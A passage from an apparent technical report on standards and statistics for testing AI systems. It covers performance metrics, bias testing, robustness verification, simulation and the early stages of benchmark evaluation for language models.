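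Precision also depends on how common the condition is. If a model with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 100,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease, it finds 950 of the 1,000 sick people and raises false alarms for 4,950 of the 99,000 healthy ones. Its precision is about 16%, because only 950 of its 5,900 alarms are correct. If the supplier tested the same model on a dataset in which half the people were sick, its precision would be 95%. A precision figure therefore means very little without the share of positive cases in the test data.

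TS 4213 covers only classification. Its draft successor, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), extends the scope to three more kinds of task, each with difficulties of its own:

- **Regression** means predicting a number, such as a house price. There is no simple right or wrong, so testers measure the size of the errors. If three predictions are off by 10,000, 10,000 and 40,000 euros, the mean absolute error is 20,000. The root mean square error, which punishes large misses more, is about 24,500.
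- **Clustering** means finding groups in data that nobody has labelled. Often no correct grouping exists, and testers have to judge whether the groups are compact, stable or useful.
- **Recommendation** means choosing items for a user. Testers usually know how people reacted to the items they saw, but not how they would have reacted to the others.

### What a score can establish

A score from a sample has a margin of error. For 950 correct answers out of 1,000, the Wilson method, a standard calculation, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 93.5% to 96.2%. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true accuracy.

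The hospital cares most about sensitivity, but this figure is less certain than its accuracy figure. The 80% sensitivity is based on only 100 tumours, and the interval runs from about 71% to 87%. Adding 9,000 healthy scans would make the accuracy figure look very precise but would not narrow this interval. The calculation also assumes that the scans are independent. If the 1,000 scans came from 200 patients, the true uncertainty would probably be larger.

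Clause 7 of TS 4213 covers significance tests, which estimate whether chance could explain a difference between models. Evaluations should report such tests or state that none were performed. The standard does not mention confidence intervals.

The introduction to ISO/IEC's text gives an example of a typical claim, that a new model has 97.8% accuracy against 96.2% for the best existing one. On 500 test images, that would be 11 errors against 19. The McNemar test, one of the methods in clause 7, uses only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two models never fail on the same image, there are 30 such images, and two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 20% of the time. If instead the new model's 11 errors are all among the old model's 19, there are only eight such images, and the new model is right on all of them. Equally good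 models would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. The two accuracy percentages are the same in both cases, which is a good reason to publish the results for each image.

Even a test with no failures leaves the true failure rate uncertain. Suppose a system completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of such a run (0.99³⁰⁰). The trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit at that confidence level is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 trials, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

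### Testing for bias

An average can also hide a group of people for whom the system works badly. Two ISO/IEC documents deal with this. In the technical report TR 24027, ISO/IEC (2021) explains where bias comes from and how to measure it. The requirements are in TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (ISO/IEC, 2024). The clauses cited below are from its final draft, which went to ballot in June 2024, four months before publication.

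In the TR 24027 method, the tester first decides which characteristics matter, such as age or sex, and chooses a fairness measure. The report calls the largest acceptable difference between groups "delta" and leaves its size to the tester. The tester then splits the test data by group, calculates the measure for each group and compares the results. If the differences are within delta, the system can count as sufficiently fair.

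The draft of TS 12791 makes much of this mandatory. An organisation must identify risks of unwanted bias and consider at-risk groups even where they are not identified in the data. It must measure the quality of its data for each at-risk group, following the process in 5259-4, and look for imbalances, missing values and a lack of variety. It must then test both the model and the whole system, since bias can enter through the user interface or through people who trust the output too readily. Test data "shall be representative", which TS 4213 only recommends.

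Testers need to know who belongs to each group before they can compare groups. A bank may leave sex out of its credit model, but other inputs can still act as proxies for it. ISO/IEC's examples of such proxies include shopping patterns for gender and music tastes for age. The draft of TS 12791 therefore requires the organisation, where it can identify the group from the available data, to attach the group label to the training data as separate information for the data checks. The bank would collect applicants' sex for testing but keep it out of the model's inputs. Collecting such data can itself raise privacy problems.

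Bias is harder to test for when characteristics combine. A system can perform equally well for men and women, and equally well across ethnic groups, but still perform poorly for women from one ethnic group. Testing these subgroups quickly reduces the sample size. If a subgroup contains 30 qualified people and the system recognises 24 of them, the confidence interval around that 80% runs from about 63% to 91%. Comparing more groups also produces more false alarms. A tester who runs ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference in a fair system.

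TS 4213 describes corrections for multiple comparisons, including one it calls the Bonferroni correction. The steps it gives are actually Holm's procedure, a less strict variant, so a report should specify the calculation as well as the name.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

The choice of fairness measure matters partly because even a good system usually cannot satisfy all of them. For example, a company might use a model to shortlist job applicants from two groups of 1,000 people each. Group A has 500 qualified applicants and group B has 200. The model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, shortlisting 80% of the qualified applicants and mistakenly shortlisting 10% of the unqualified ones.

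In group A, it shortlists 400 qualified and 50 unqualified people. In group B, it shortlists 160 qualified and 80 unqualified people. The outcome depends on which comparison the company makes:

| Measure | What has to be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of opportunity | True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Equalised odds | Both of these rates | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% |
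| Demographic parity | Share shortlisted | 45% | 24% |
| Predictive parity | Precision | 89% | 67% |

The model passes the first three tests perfectly and fails the last two by a wide margin. ISO/IEC TR 24027 defines the first four measures. It does not define predictive parity, but it does suggest calculating precision for subgroups.

The cause is arithmetic. If *b* is the base rate, meaning the share of a group that is qualified, then:

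precision = (true positive rate × *b*) / (true positive rate × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*))

If two groups have the same two error rates but different values of *b*, their precision must differ, as long as the model makes some false positive errors and finds some qualified people. The company can fix one measure only by making another worse. To raise precision in group B to 89% while still finding 80% of its qualified applicants, it would have to cut that group's false positive rate to 2.5%. An unqualified applicant from group A would then be four times as likely to make the shortlist as one from group B. To shortlist 45% of each group, the company would have to take 450 people from group B, where only 200 are qualified, so precision there could not exceed 44%.

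Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier cannot have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had reached a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: a score of 70% means a 70% chance of a positive outcome in every group, the average score of people with positive outcomes is the same in every group, and so is the average score of people with negative outcomes. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

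Both papers followed a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both statements could be true because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

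The dispute was about which errors matter. Equality of opportunity protects qualified people from rejection. Predictive parity ensures that a positive result means the same thing for everyone, which matters to whoever acts on it. The case for demographic parity is strongest when the base rates are unreliable, for example because past managers rated good workers from group B as unqualified.

ISO/IEC leaves the choice between these aims open. According to TR 24027, the main challenge is to find the right measures for the context. The draft of TS 12791 requires the organisation to document why it selected its measures. Because organisations can choose different measures, a claim that a system "passed a bias test" needs to include the name of the measure and the size of delta. CEN and CENELEC are preparing separate European texts on accuracy and bias for the AI Act.

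### Justifying a pass mark

Clause 5.1.6 of the draft of TS 12791 sets detailed rules for acceptance criteria. The organisation shall define its tolerances before evaluating the system and justify them in its documentation. Criteria shall be testable, and those for outputs shall be quantitative, such as a maximum false negative rate. Where performance differs between groups, the organisation shall inform the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. It shall also declare which stakeholders took part in the decision, and those stakeholders shall indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. The clause sets no figures, so the organisation has to find its own, except in fields such as biometrics, where some schemes set numbers.

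An organisation can base the pass mark on existing practice. If a hospital's current procedure finds 82% of tumours, the hospital can require a new model to find at least as many on the same scans. This is easy to defend, since patients will be no worse off on that measure. But current practice may be poor, and a model that only matches it can have the same faults.

A more direct argument starts from how serious each kind of error is. Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a result counts as positive. When a classifier looks for tumours in scans, a lower cut-off finds more of them but raises more false alarms. An annex to TS 4213 gives the error rates of one classifier at five cut-offs. The next table applies those rates to 1,000 scans with 100 tumours and adds up the errors, first counting a missed tumour the same as a false alarm and then counting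 it as 20 times as serious.

| Cut-off | Tumours missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts as 1 | Cost if a miss counts as 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82 | 0 | 82 | 1,640 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 18 | 50 | 658 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 27 | 52 | 527 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 126 | 130 | 206 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 531 | 531 | 531 |

The best cut-off is 0.9 if a miss and a false alarm count equally, and 0.3 if a miss counts 20 times as much. The hospital can then derive its pass mark from the total weighted error it is willing to accept. Both the cut-off and the pass mark depend on the factor of 20, which is a judgement about patients' lives and doctors' time. The draft of TS 25058 recommends setting the cut-off "together with the business users". That seems too narrow for a hospital, whose patients suffer most of the harm from a miss. The stakeholder rules in TS 12791 suit this case better.

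Many organisations compare AI systems with human performance instead. ISO/IEC TR 24027 notes this practice but sees a benefit in stating the limits statistically as well. "As good as a radiologist" could mean as good as the average radiologist, the best one in the hospital or one at the end of a night shift. The comparison is also unfair if the doctors in the test see only the image, because they normally have the patient's history too. A model may also make as many errors as a doctor but different ones. If it misses every case of one rare cancer, every hospital that uses it will miss that cancer.

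Whichever argument the organisation uses, the pass mark has to allow for chance. Suppose the rule is "at least 95% correct on 1,000 images". A model with a true accuracy of 94% will pass about one time in ten, while one with a true accuracy of exactly 95% will fail nearly half the time. An organisation that wants to be confident that true accuracy is at least 95% should require the lower end of the confidence interval to reach that level, which takes 964 correct answers instead of 950.

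A stricter rule of this kind can require a lot of test data. Suppose the hospital requires the lower end of the interval for sensitivity to reach 90%. A model that finds 95% of the tumours in the test would pass only if the test included at least about 140 tumours. If only 1% of patients have a tumour, the hospital would have to collect scans from about 14,000 patients. It could add known tumour cases from its archive instead, but then the precision and accuracy it measured would no longer apply to its ordinary patients.

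### When the labels are wrong

All these calculations treat the labels as correct, but often some are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller examined ten widely used datasets and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong. For the validation set of ImageNet, an image collection, the estimate was at least 6%.

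A few wrong labels in a test set can make even a perfect model fail. If 5% of the labels in a two-class test are wrong, a perfect model will score 95%. A model that is right 97% of the time will score about 92%, provided its errors are unrelated to those in the labels. Both fail if the pass mark is 96%. Only models that share some of the labellers' mistakes can pass, and they may well have learned those mistakes from training data that the same people labelled.

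The draft of TS 12791 warns organisations not to assume that manual labels are high quality. It suggests mixing in items with known answers, checking samples and comparing several people's labels for the same item. For labels that depend on expert judgement, TR 24027 mentions double-blind reviews. TS 4213 recommends reporting how reliable the ground truth is. Readers can then at least see that a one-percentage-point difference means little when 5% of the labels are in doubt.

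These checks find careless mistakes, but labels can also accurately record the wrong thing. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes such a case. An American system chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, as a proxy for how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so at the same risk score Black patients were considerably sicker. The paper estimates that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testers who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong, because the cost figures were correct.

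The draft of TS 12791 requires an organisation, under data sources, to consider how labels that stand in for something unobservable can have unintended effects, if appropriate to the use case. A label has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and neither a larger sample nor a higher pass mark can make up for a label that lacks it.

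## Testing robustness: statistics, simulation and proof

A model that meets its pass mark on the test data can still fail when a camera lens gets dirty or a hospital buys a new scanner. Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance when inputs or conditions change. Testers can change the inputs and count the failures, or run the system in a simulated world. For some neural networks, they can also prove that no change of a given kind causes a failure.

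The main documents are the three parts of the 24029 series. The contents list of Part 1, reprinted in CEN/CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023), divides the methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Formal methods use mathematical proof, and empirical methods include field trials and benchmarking. Part 2 covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, according to the scope in CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. The draft of Part 3, also published in Britain as BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), covers statistical methods. Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) report in *Review of EU and international standards* that GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI in safety-critical devices, began with 886 standards and chose only Parts 1 and 2 for detailed study.

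The draft of 42119-3 covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, which it treats as a complement to testing, not a form of it. The clauses cited here come from the text that ISO/IEC (2025) put to a ballot in July 2025. The draft went back to the committee that October, and ISO/IEC later registered a redraft, which may be worded differently.

### What a robustness claim has to contain

A robustness claim can be tested only if it specifies a set of inputs, a permitted change and a property that must hold. The claim that a model "is robust to noise" is too vague to test. A testable claim is that, for each of 1,000 given scans, the model's diagnosis stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 2 of its 255 steps of brightness. In the draft of 42119-3, such a claim consists of a precondition on the input *x*, the network's calculation *y* = *f*(*x*), and a postcondition on the output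 *y*.

The smallest useful example is a network with two inputs and two neurons:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

ReLU, a very common building block, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = 0.2, the network calculates 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Suppose the claim is that *y* stays above 0.1 as long as neither input changes by more than a limit ε (epsilon).

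A claim of this kind concerns stability, not correctness. As with metamorphic tests, a model that always gives the same answer would pass, so a robustness figure needs an accuracy figure beside it. Stability is popular with researchers because it is easy to define mathematically. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a proof needs a precise mathematical definition of correctness, and that anyone who had one would probably not need a neural network. No formula defines which pixels show a pedestrian, for example. Comparing a model's answers for a picture and slightly altered versions of it avoids the need for such a formula, but provides no information about pictures unlike those in the test set.

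### Sampling and searching for failures

The statistical approach is to change each input at random many times and count the failures. It works on a system of any size and needs access only to the outputs, but it can miss rare failures. In the small network with ε = 0.155, the claim is false, but only about 1.6% of the permitted inputs violate it. A tester who tries 100 of them at random has a 20% chance of seeing no failure. In an image classifier with 150,528 inputs, the share of permitted inputs that fail can be far smaller.

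A tester can also search for failures deliberately. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) that changes too small for a person to notice could make image classifiers give wrong answers. To find such changes, an attacker calculates how the output responds to each input and moves every input in the most harmful direction. In the small network, lowering *x*₂ lowers *y*, so the attacker reduces *x*₂ as far as ε allows, to 0.045. This single step lowers the output to 0.09, a result that 100 random trials could miss.

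An unsuccessful attack is weak evidence of robustness, because a better one may succeed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven worked mainly by making the attacker's calculation unreliable, and the researchers' adapted attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. A test report that gives accuracy "under attack" should therefore specify the attack and how long it ran.

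### Proving a claim

A proof covers all the permitted inputs at once, even though there are infinitely many. The simplest method replaces each number with a range. With ε = 0.05, *x*₁ lies between 0.65 and 0.75 and *x*₂ between 0.15 and 0.25. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is then at least 0.8, and the difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at most 0.6, so *y* is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. This is above 0.1, which proves the claim.

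| ε | Range of *x*₁ + *x*₂ | Range of *x*₁ − *x*₂ | Interval bound: *y* is at least | True minimum of *y* | Is *y* always above 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes, and the method proves it |
| 0.1 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | Yes, but the method cannot prove it |
| 0.2 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 | No |

With ε = 0.1 the claim is still true, but the bound is too loose to show it. The sum is smallest when *x*₁ is 0.6, and the difference is largest when *x*₁ is 0.8. The method combines these two extremes although *x*₁ cannot have both values at once. The resulting looseness grows with the depth of the network. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used intervals in place of tighter bounds in parts of some test networks. The final bounds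 moved by up to about 6 in a network with four layers and by up to 792 in one with six.

One remedy is to divide the problem. If the tester cuts the range of *x*₁ into four equal slices and calculates the bound for each, the result is at least 0.15 every time, which proves the claim for ε = 0.1. This method is called "branch and bound". Another remedy is to track each value as a formula in the inputs instead of a range. Both ReLUs receive only positive numbers here, so *y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which is never below 0.2.

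Calculating with ranges is a form of abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with a simpler description that is certain to include them. ISO/IEC also mentions sorting values into positive, negative and zero. That would be too coarse for the small network, because a positive number minus a positive number can have any sign.

Constraint solving instead looks for a counterexample. The tester gives a solver the permitted inputs, the network's arithmetic and the opposite of the desired property as conditions to satisfy together. For ε = 0.1, the solver looks for an *x*₁ between 0.6 and 0.8 and an *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3 that make *y* 0.1 or less. There are none, which proves the claim. For ε = 0.2, it could return *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = 0, where *y* is 0. The difficulty is that each undecided ReLU can be on or off, so a network with *k* of them has up to 2ᵏ cases. With 50, there can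 be more than a thousand trillion.

### Soundness and completeness

A verification method is sound if every claim it reports as proved is true, and complete if it proves every true claim. The interval method is sound because it never reports a false claim as proved, but it is incomplete because it cannot prove the true claim for ε = 0.1. An exact solver with unlimited time and exact arithmetic would be both sound and complete.

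Clause 7.2.2 of the 42119-3 draft contains these definitions, but just before them it gives a different pair, in which soundness is the ability to "correctly identify all valid behaviours" and completeness is the same ability for invalid ones. The interval method would not be sound by the earlier definition, because it fails to identify the valid behaviour at ε = 0.1, but it is sound by the later one. The draft then calls abstract interpretation "sound but potentially incomplete", which makes sense only with the later pair. A supplier who calls a tool "sound" should therefore say which definition they mean, since a buyer mainly needs to know whether the tool can approve a network that fails.

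If a solver cannot reach an answer, the ISO/IEC draft suggests strengthening the precondition, the postcondition or both until it can. A stronger precondition allows fewer inputs. In the small network, a tester who replaced ε = 0.1 with ε = 0.05 might get a proof, but of a weaker claim. Strengthening the postcondition is safer because proving that *y* is above 0.15 also proves that it is above 0.1. However, a counterexample to the stronger property may not violate the original one. The test report should state both the original claim and the one the solver proved.

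### How large the networks can be

Developers of verifiers compare their tools every year in a public competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the latest round, which ended in Lisbon in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems (94%), proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on six sets of problems.

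| Task | Parameters in the largest network | Proved | Disproved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences to a chatbot | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Recognising objects indoors as a camera moves | 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifying photographs with VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifying small pictures with vision transformers | 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
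| Recognising traffic signs with binarised networks | 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Progress on the aircraft networks has been fast. The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools have now solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. But a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning tool solved every problem on VGG-16, a classifier with 138 million parameters, but failed to solve more than a third of the problems on transformers with about 70,000 parameters. The tool's developers, who proposed the transformer problems, had already simplified these networks, which classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly.

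Robustness is even harder to prove for language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to check whether tiny changes to its internal representation of the text can alter its next word. The method relies on a safety factor. Raising this factor from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the unsound results that sampling had revealed, but at one size of change it also cut the share of cases certified from 54% to 40%. This is good evidence that the remaining certificates are right, but not proof, because sampling can miss failures.

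The sentence classifiers in the table show one way to work around the problem. A large language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network uses those numbers to decide, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The proof covers only the small network. If the language model turns an unusual wording into numbers outside the range the tester chose, the proof does not apply to that wording.

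Verifying even a modest network provides information that an ordinary test cannot. Ladner and colleagues include a classifier that labels 83.5% of a set of small pictures correctly. The verifier proved that 66.0% of the pictures stay correctly labelled when each pixel changes by up to 2/255, and it ran out of time on another 6.6%. The true share is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version of the network, the range is 60.3% to 74.6%. The wider network has a lower proven share but could still be more robust, and a buyer who compares only the proven shares would not know this.

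### What NP-hardness implies

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. Ladner and colleagues illustrate why with a set of problems, each of which turns a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables into a network whose output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly check every such network would also solve all these puzzles quickly.

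The result implies that, unless P = NP, every complete verifier will be slow on some networks. A particular network may still be easy to verify, and the competition winner solved all 100 of the puzzle networks. The result also doesn't limit sound but incomplete methods, which can be fast because they are allowed to answer "unknown". Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. The 42119-3 draft states that NP-hardness makes "the verification of even basic properties computationally hard", which is true in the worst case but too pessimistic about practice.

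Memory can limit verification before time does. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that the weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 gigabytes before the verifier has calculated any bounds. They spread the weights over two processors, which cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds.

### Whether to trust a verifier

A verifier is software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

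The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a failure must produce an input that causes it, but the error goes unnoticed if all the tools wrongly report a proof. To catch such errors, one set of problems contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. A longer-term goal is to require each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate, simpler program can check.

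Rounding is another source of doubt. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but real processors round numbers, so a network can behave slightly differently on different hardware. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such details can determine whether a result very close to the limit counts as a counterexample. An organisation can allow for this by requiring a margin, such as proving that *y* stays above 0.11 when the requirement is 0.1.

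### Simulation

Proof is infeasible for most complete vehicles and robots, whose actions change what their sensors detect next. If a car brakes late, for example, a pedestrian ahead appears closer in the next camera image. Testers therefore connect the system to a simulator, which calculates how the vehicle moves, generates the next sensor readings and repeats this many times a second. They vary conditions such as the pedestrian's speed, the light and the state of the road, and record collisions and near misses.

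Clause 7.3.2 of the 42119-3 draft recommends simulation for physical systems with AI components. ISO/IEC gives safety as one reason, since nobody is hurt in a simulated crash. Simulation is also fast, and testers can repeat rare and dangerous situations as often as they like. They can also start before all parts of the system are available.

Simulated testing depends on the simulator being accurate. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the car brakes at once. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, typical of a dry road, it stops after 14 metres. With 0.4, which is possible on a wet road, it needs about 25. If the simulator uses 0.7 for both, the simulated car will always stop in time in the rain, when a real car on that wet road would hit the pedestrian. A million runs would make the estimated collision rate very precise but would not correct this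 error.

Two studies suggest that this is a practical problem. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2021), Markus Borg and colleagues ran the same tests of a pedestrian-detection system in two industry-grade simulators. The simulators revealed several of the same weaknesses, but they differed notably in which tests led to safety violations and in how the cars and pedestrians moved. In *Mind the Gap!* (2022), Andrea Stocco, Brian Pulfer and Paolo Tonella compared a small physical car with its virtual counterpart. Many results carried over, but some important ones did not.

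Testers can check a simulation by running the same scenarios on a test track and comparing the outcomes. This works for ordinary braking but much less well for a child running out at night in heavy rain, which is the kind of case they want to simulate. They can also check parts of the simulation separately, for example by comparing the tyre model with measured braking distances and the camera model with real photographs. They then have to assume that the parts also work together in conditions where nobody has compared them with reality. A test report should state which conditions the comparison data covers. Traffic can also change after the comparison. ISO/IEC notes that developers have tested self-driving cars mostly among human drivers, who may become a smaller share of traffic.

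Some proofs depend on a simulator too. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. Verifying the network for all possible camera images is infeasible, so the researchers put an image generator in front of it. The generator produces a view of the runway from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce, but it does not cover puddles, for example, if the generator never produces them.

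### Artificial and natural changes

Most proofs and many tests use small artificial changes to the input, such as altering each pixel slightly. Organisations usually worry about natural changes, such as different weather, cameras or patients. Robustness to artificial changes is useful evidence of robustness to natural ones only if the two kinds of robustness are correlated.

The indoor camera problems in the table above are an attempt to prove robustness to natural changes. The researchers moved a simulated camera, recorded the highest and lowest value each pixel took, and required verifiers to cover every value in between. The winner solved 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than a robot's camera vibrates.

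*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), by Rohan Taori and colleagues, compared the effects of artificial and natural changes on image classifiers, evaluating 204 models under 213 test conditions. Models that are better on ordinary pictures also tend to be better on changed ones, so the researchers measured how much better each model did on changed pictures than its ordinary accuracy would predict. By this measure, robustness to artificial changes often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data helped most but did not close the gap in accuracy between ordinary and changed pictures.

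Dan Hendrycks and colleagues disputed part of this in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021). They found that training on artificially altered pictures helped with some natural changes, including real blurred photographs, but not with others, such as pictures from different countries. Dong Yin and colleagues reported in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) that training models to resist random noise often made them worse at handling fog or changes in contrast.

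These findings are compatible if robustness is a collection of separate abilities. Artificial blur is a reasonable stand-in for real blur because it affects the picture in a similar way, but neither closely resembles the changes found in pictures from a new country. The evidence comes mostly from image classifiers, so it may not apply equally to other systems. Still, a supplier who has proved stability for changes of 2/255 per pixel has shown little about how the system performs in snow. To find that out, the buyer should ask for results on pictures taken in snow.

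### Choosing the changes, their size and the share

The scope statements of the 24029 series and the 42119-3 draft do not specify which changes a system must withstand. The answer depends on how the system is used. For the bank's loan model in the earlier example, rounding an applicant's income to the nearest hundred euros should not change the decision, but losing a job probably should. The organisation can start from its list of risks when choosing which changes to test. CEN and CENELEC are preparing a separate European text on robustness for the AI Act.

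The organisation also has to choose how large a change to test, and this choice strongly affects the result. In the 2026 competition, the best certified accuracy on one set of small pictures was 66% for changes of up to 2/255 and 35% for changes of up to 8/255, with networks trained for each size. One defensible way to set the limit is to measure the variation that occurs in practice. For example, a hospital could scan the same test object 50 times and measure how much each pixel varies. The limit also has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same, since a large enough change turns a picture of a 3 into an 8.

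Finally, the organisation must decide what share of inputs has to withstand the changes, and the result depends on how it counts failures. Suppose a tester makes 100 changed versions of each of 1,000 images, and the model fails on 1,000 of the resulting 100,000, a failure rate of 1%. If it fails on one version of every image, no image withstood all the changes. If it fails on every version of ten images, 99% of the images did. The model would meet a pass mark of "99% robust" in the second case, but in the first case only if the 99% refers to changed versions rather than images.

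## Testing systems that generate text or act on their own

A text generator rarely has a single correct output, and a system that acts on its own can do damage before anybody checks its work. SC 42 has projects on testing text generators and on red teaming, but both were at the first drafting stage in summer 2026. Until they are finished, testers have to rely mostly on guidance from government institutes.

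### What exists and what is still a draft

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Approved work item, August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Quality of systems that turn a text prompt into text | Approved work item, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language-processing systems | Approved work item when Singapore proposed 42119-8 |
| ISO/IEC TR 42106 | Benchmarking of AI quality | Final draft; at the publication stage since February 2026 |
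| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | First public draft, 30 January 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark tests | Published 19 February 2026 |

Singapore proposed 42119-8. When SC 42 met there in April 2026, SmartCitiesWorld described it as the first international standard of its kind, but it is still an early text for a technical specification, and nobody can claim conformity with it yet. According to the proposal (BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*), current methods are fragmented and developers are asking for standard ones. The document will list what an assessment has to address but will not give "specific quantitative technical details", such as a minimum number of prompts. If that does not change, testers could conform with either 50 prompts or 5,000.

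The proposal relies on ISO project 23282 for much of the detail on scoring language systems. The project may have advanced since the proposal was written, so anyone citing 23282 should check its current stage in ISO's catalogue.

The final draft in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TR 42106* defines a benchmark as a "reference point against which comparisons can be made", so a pass mark of 90% would be one. Engineers normally use the word for a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The draft examines whether organisations could set different reference values for different systems, depending on their complexity and context of use. It contrasts a simple model that picks advertisements by estimated income with a large neural network that decides on housing loans. As a technical report, it contains no requirements.

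NIST's guidance is closer to what a tester needs day to day. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents AI 800-2 as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices in three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March 2026. In late November, NIST's list of updates still showed no final version but included a newer draft on "uplift", or how much an AI system adds to what a person can already do.

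NAAIMES, a network of government institutes whose ten members include Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU, built on the NIST draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document gives outside evaluators steps for running existing benchmarks. It does not cover how to build new benchmarks or interpret the results.

### Running a benchmark test

Suppose the bank from the loan example wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about loans, and has two language models to choose from. (The bank and its figures are again invented.)

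Evaluators first have to define what they are measuring. "Helpfulness" is too vague, but a tester can score whether a model "gives correct answers about repayment terms and never promises a loan." NAAIMES advises evaluators to write this definition before they choose a benchmark, and to read the test questions themselves where they can. A public set of finance exam questions might be well made and still reveal little about how a model handles a worried customer. If two models both score 98% on it, the questions are also too easy to show which model is better, a problem evaluators call saturation.

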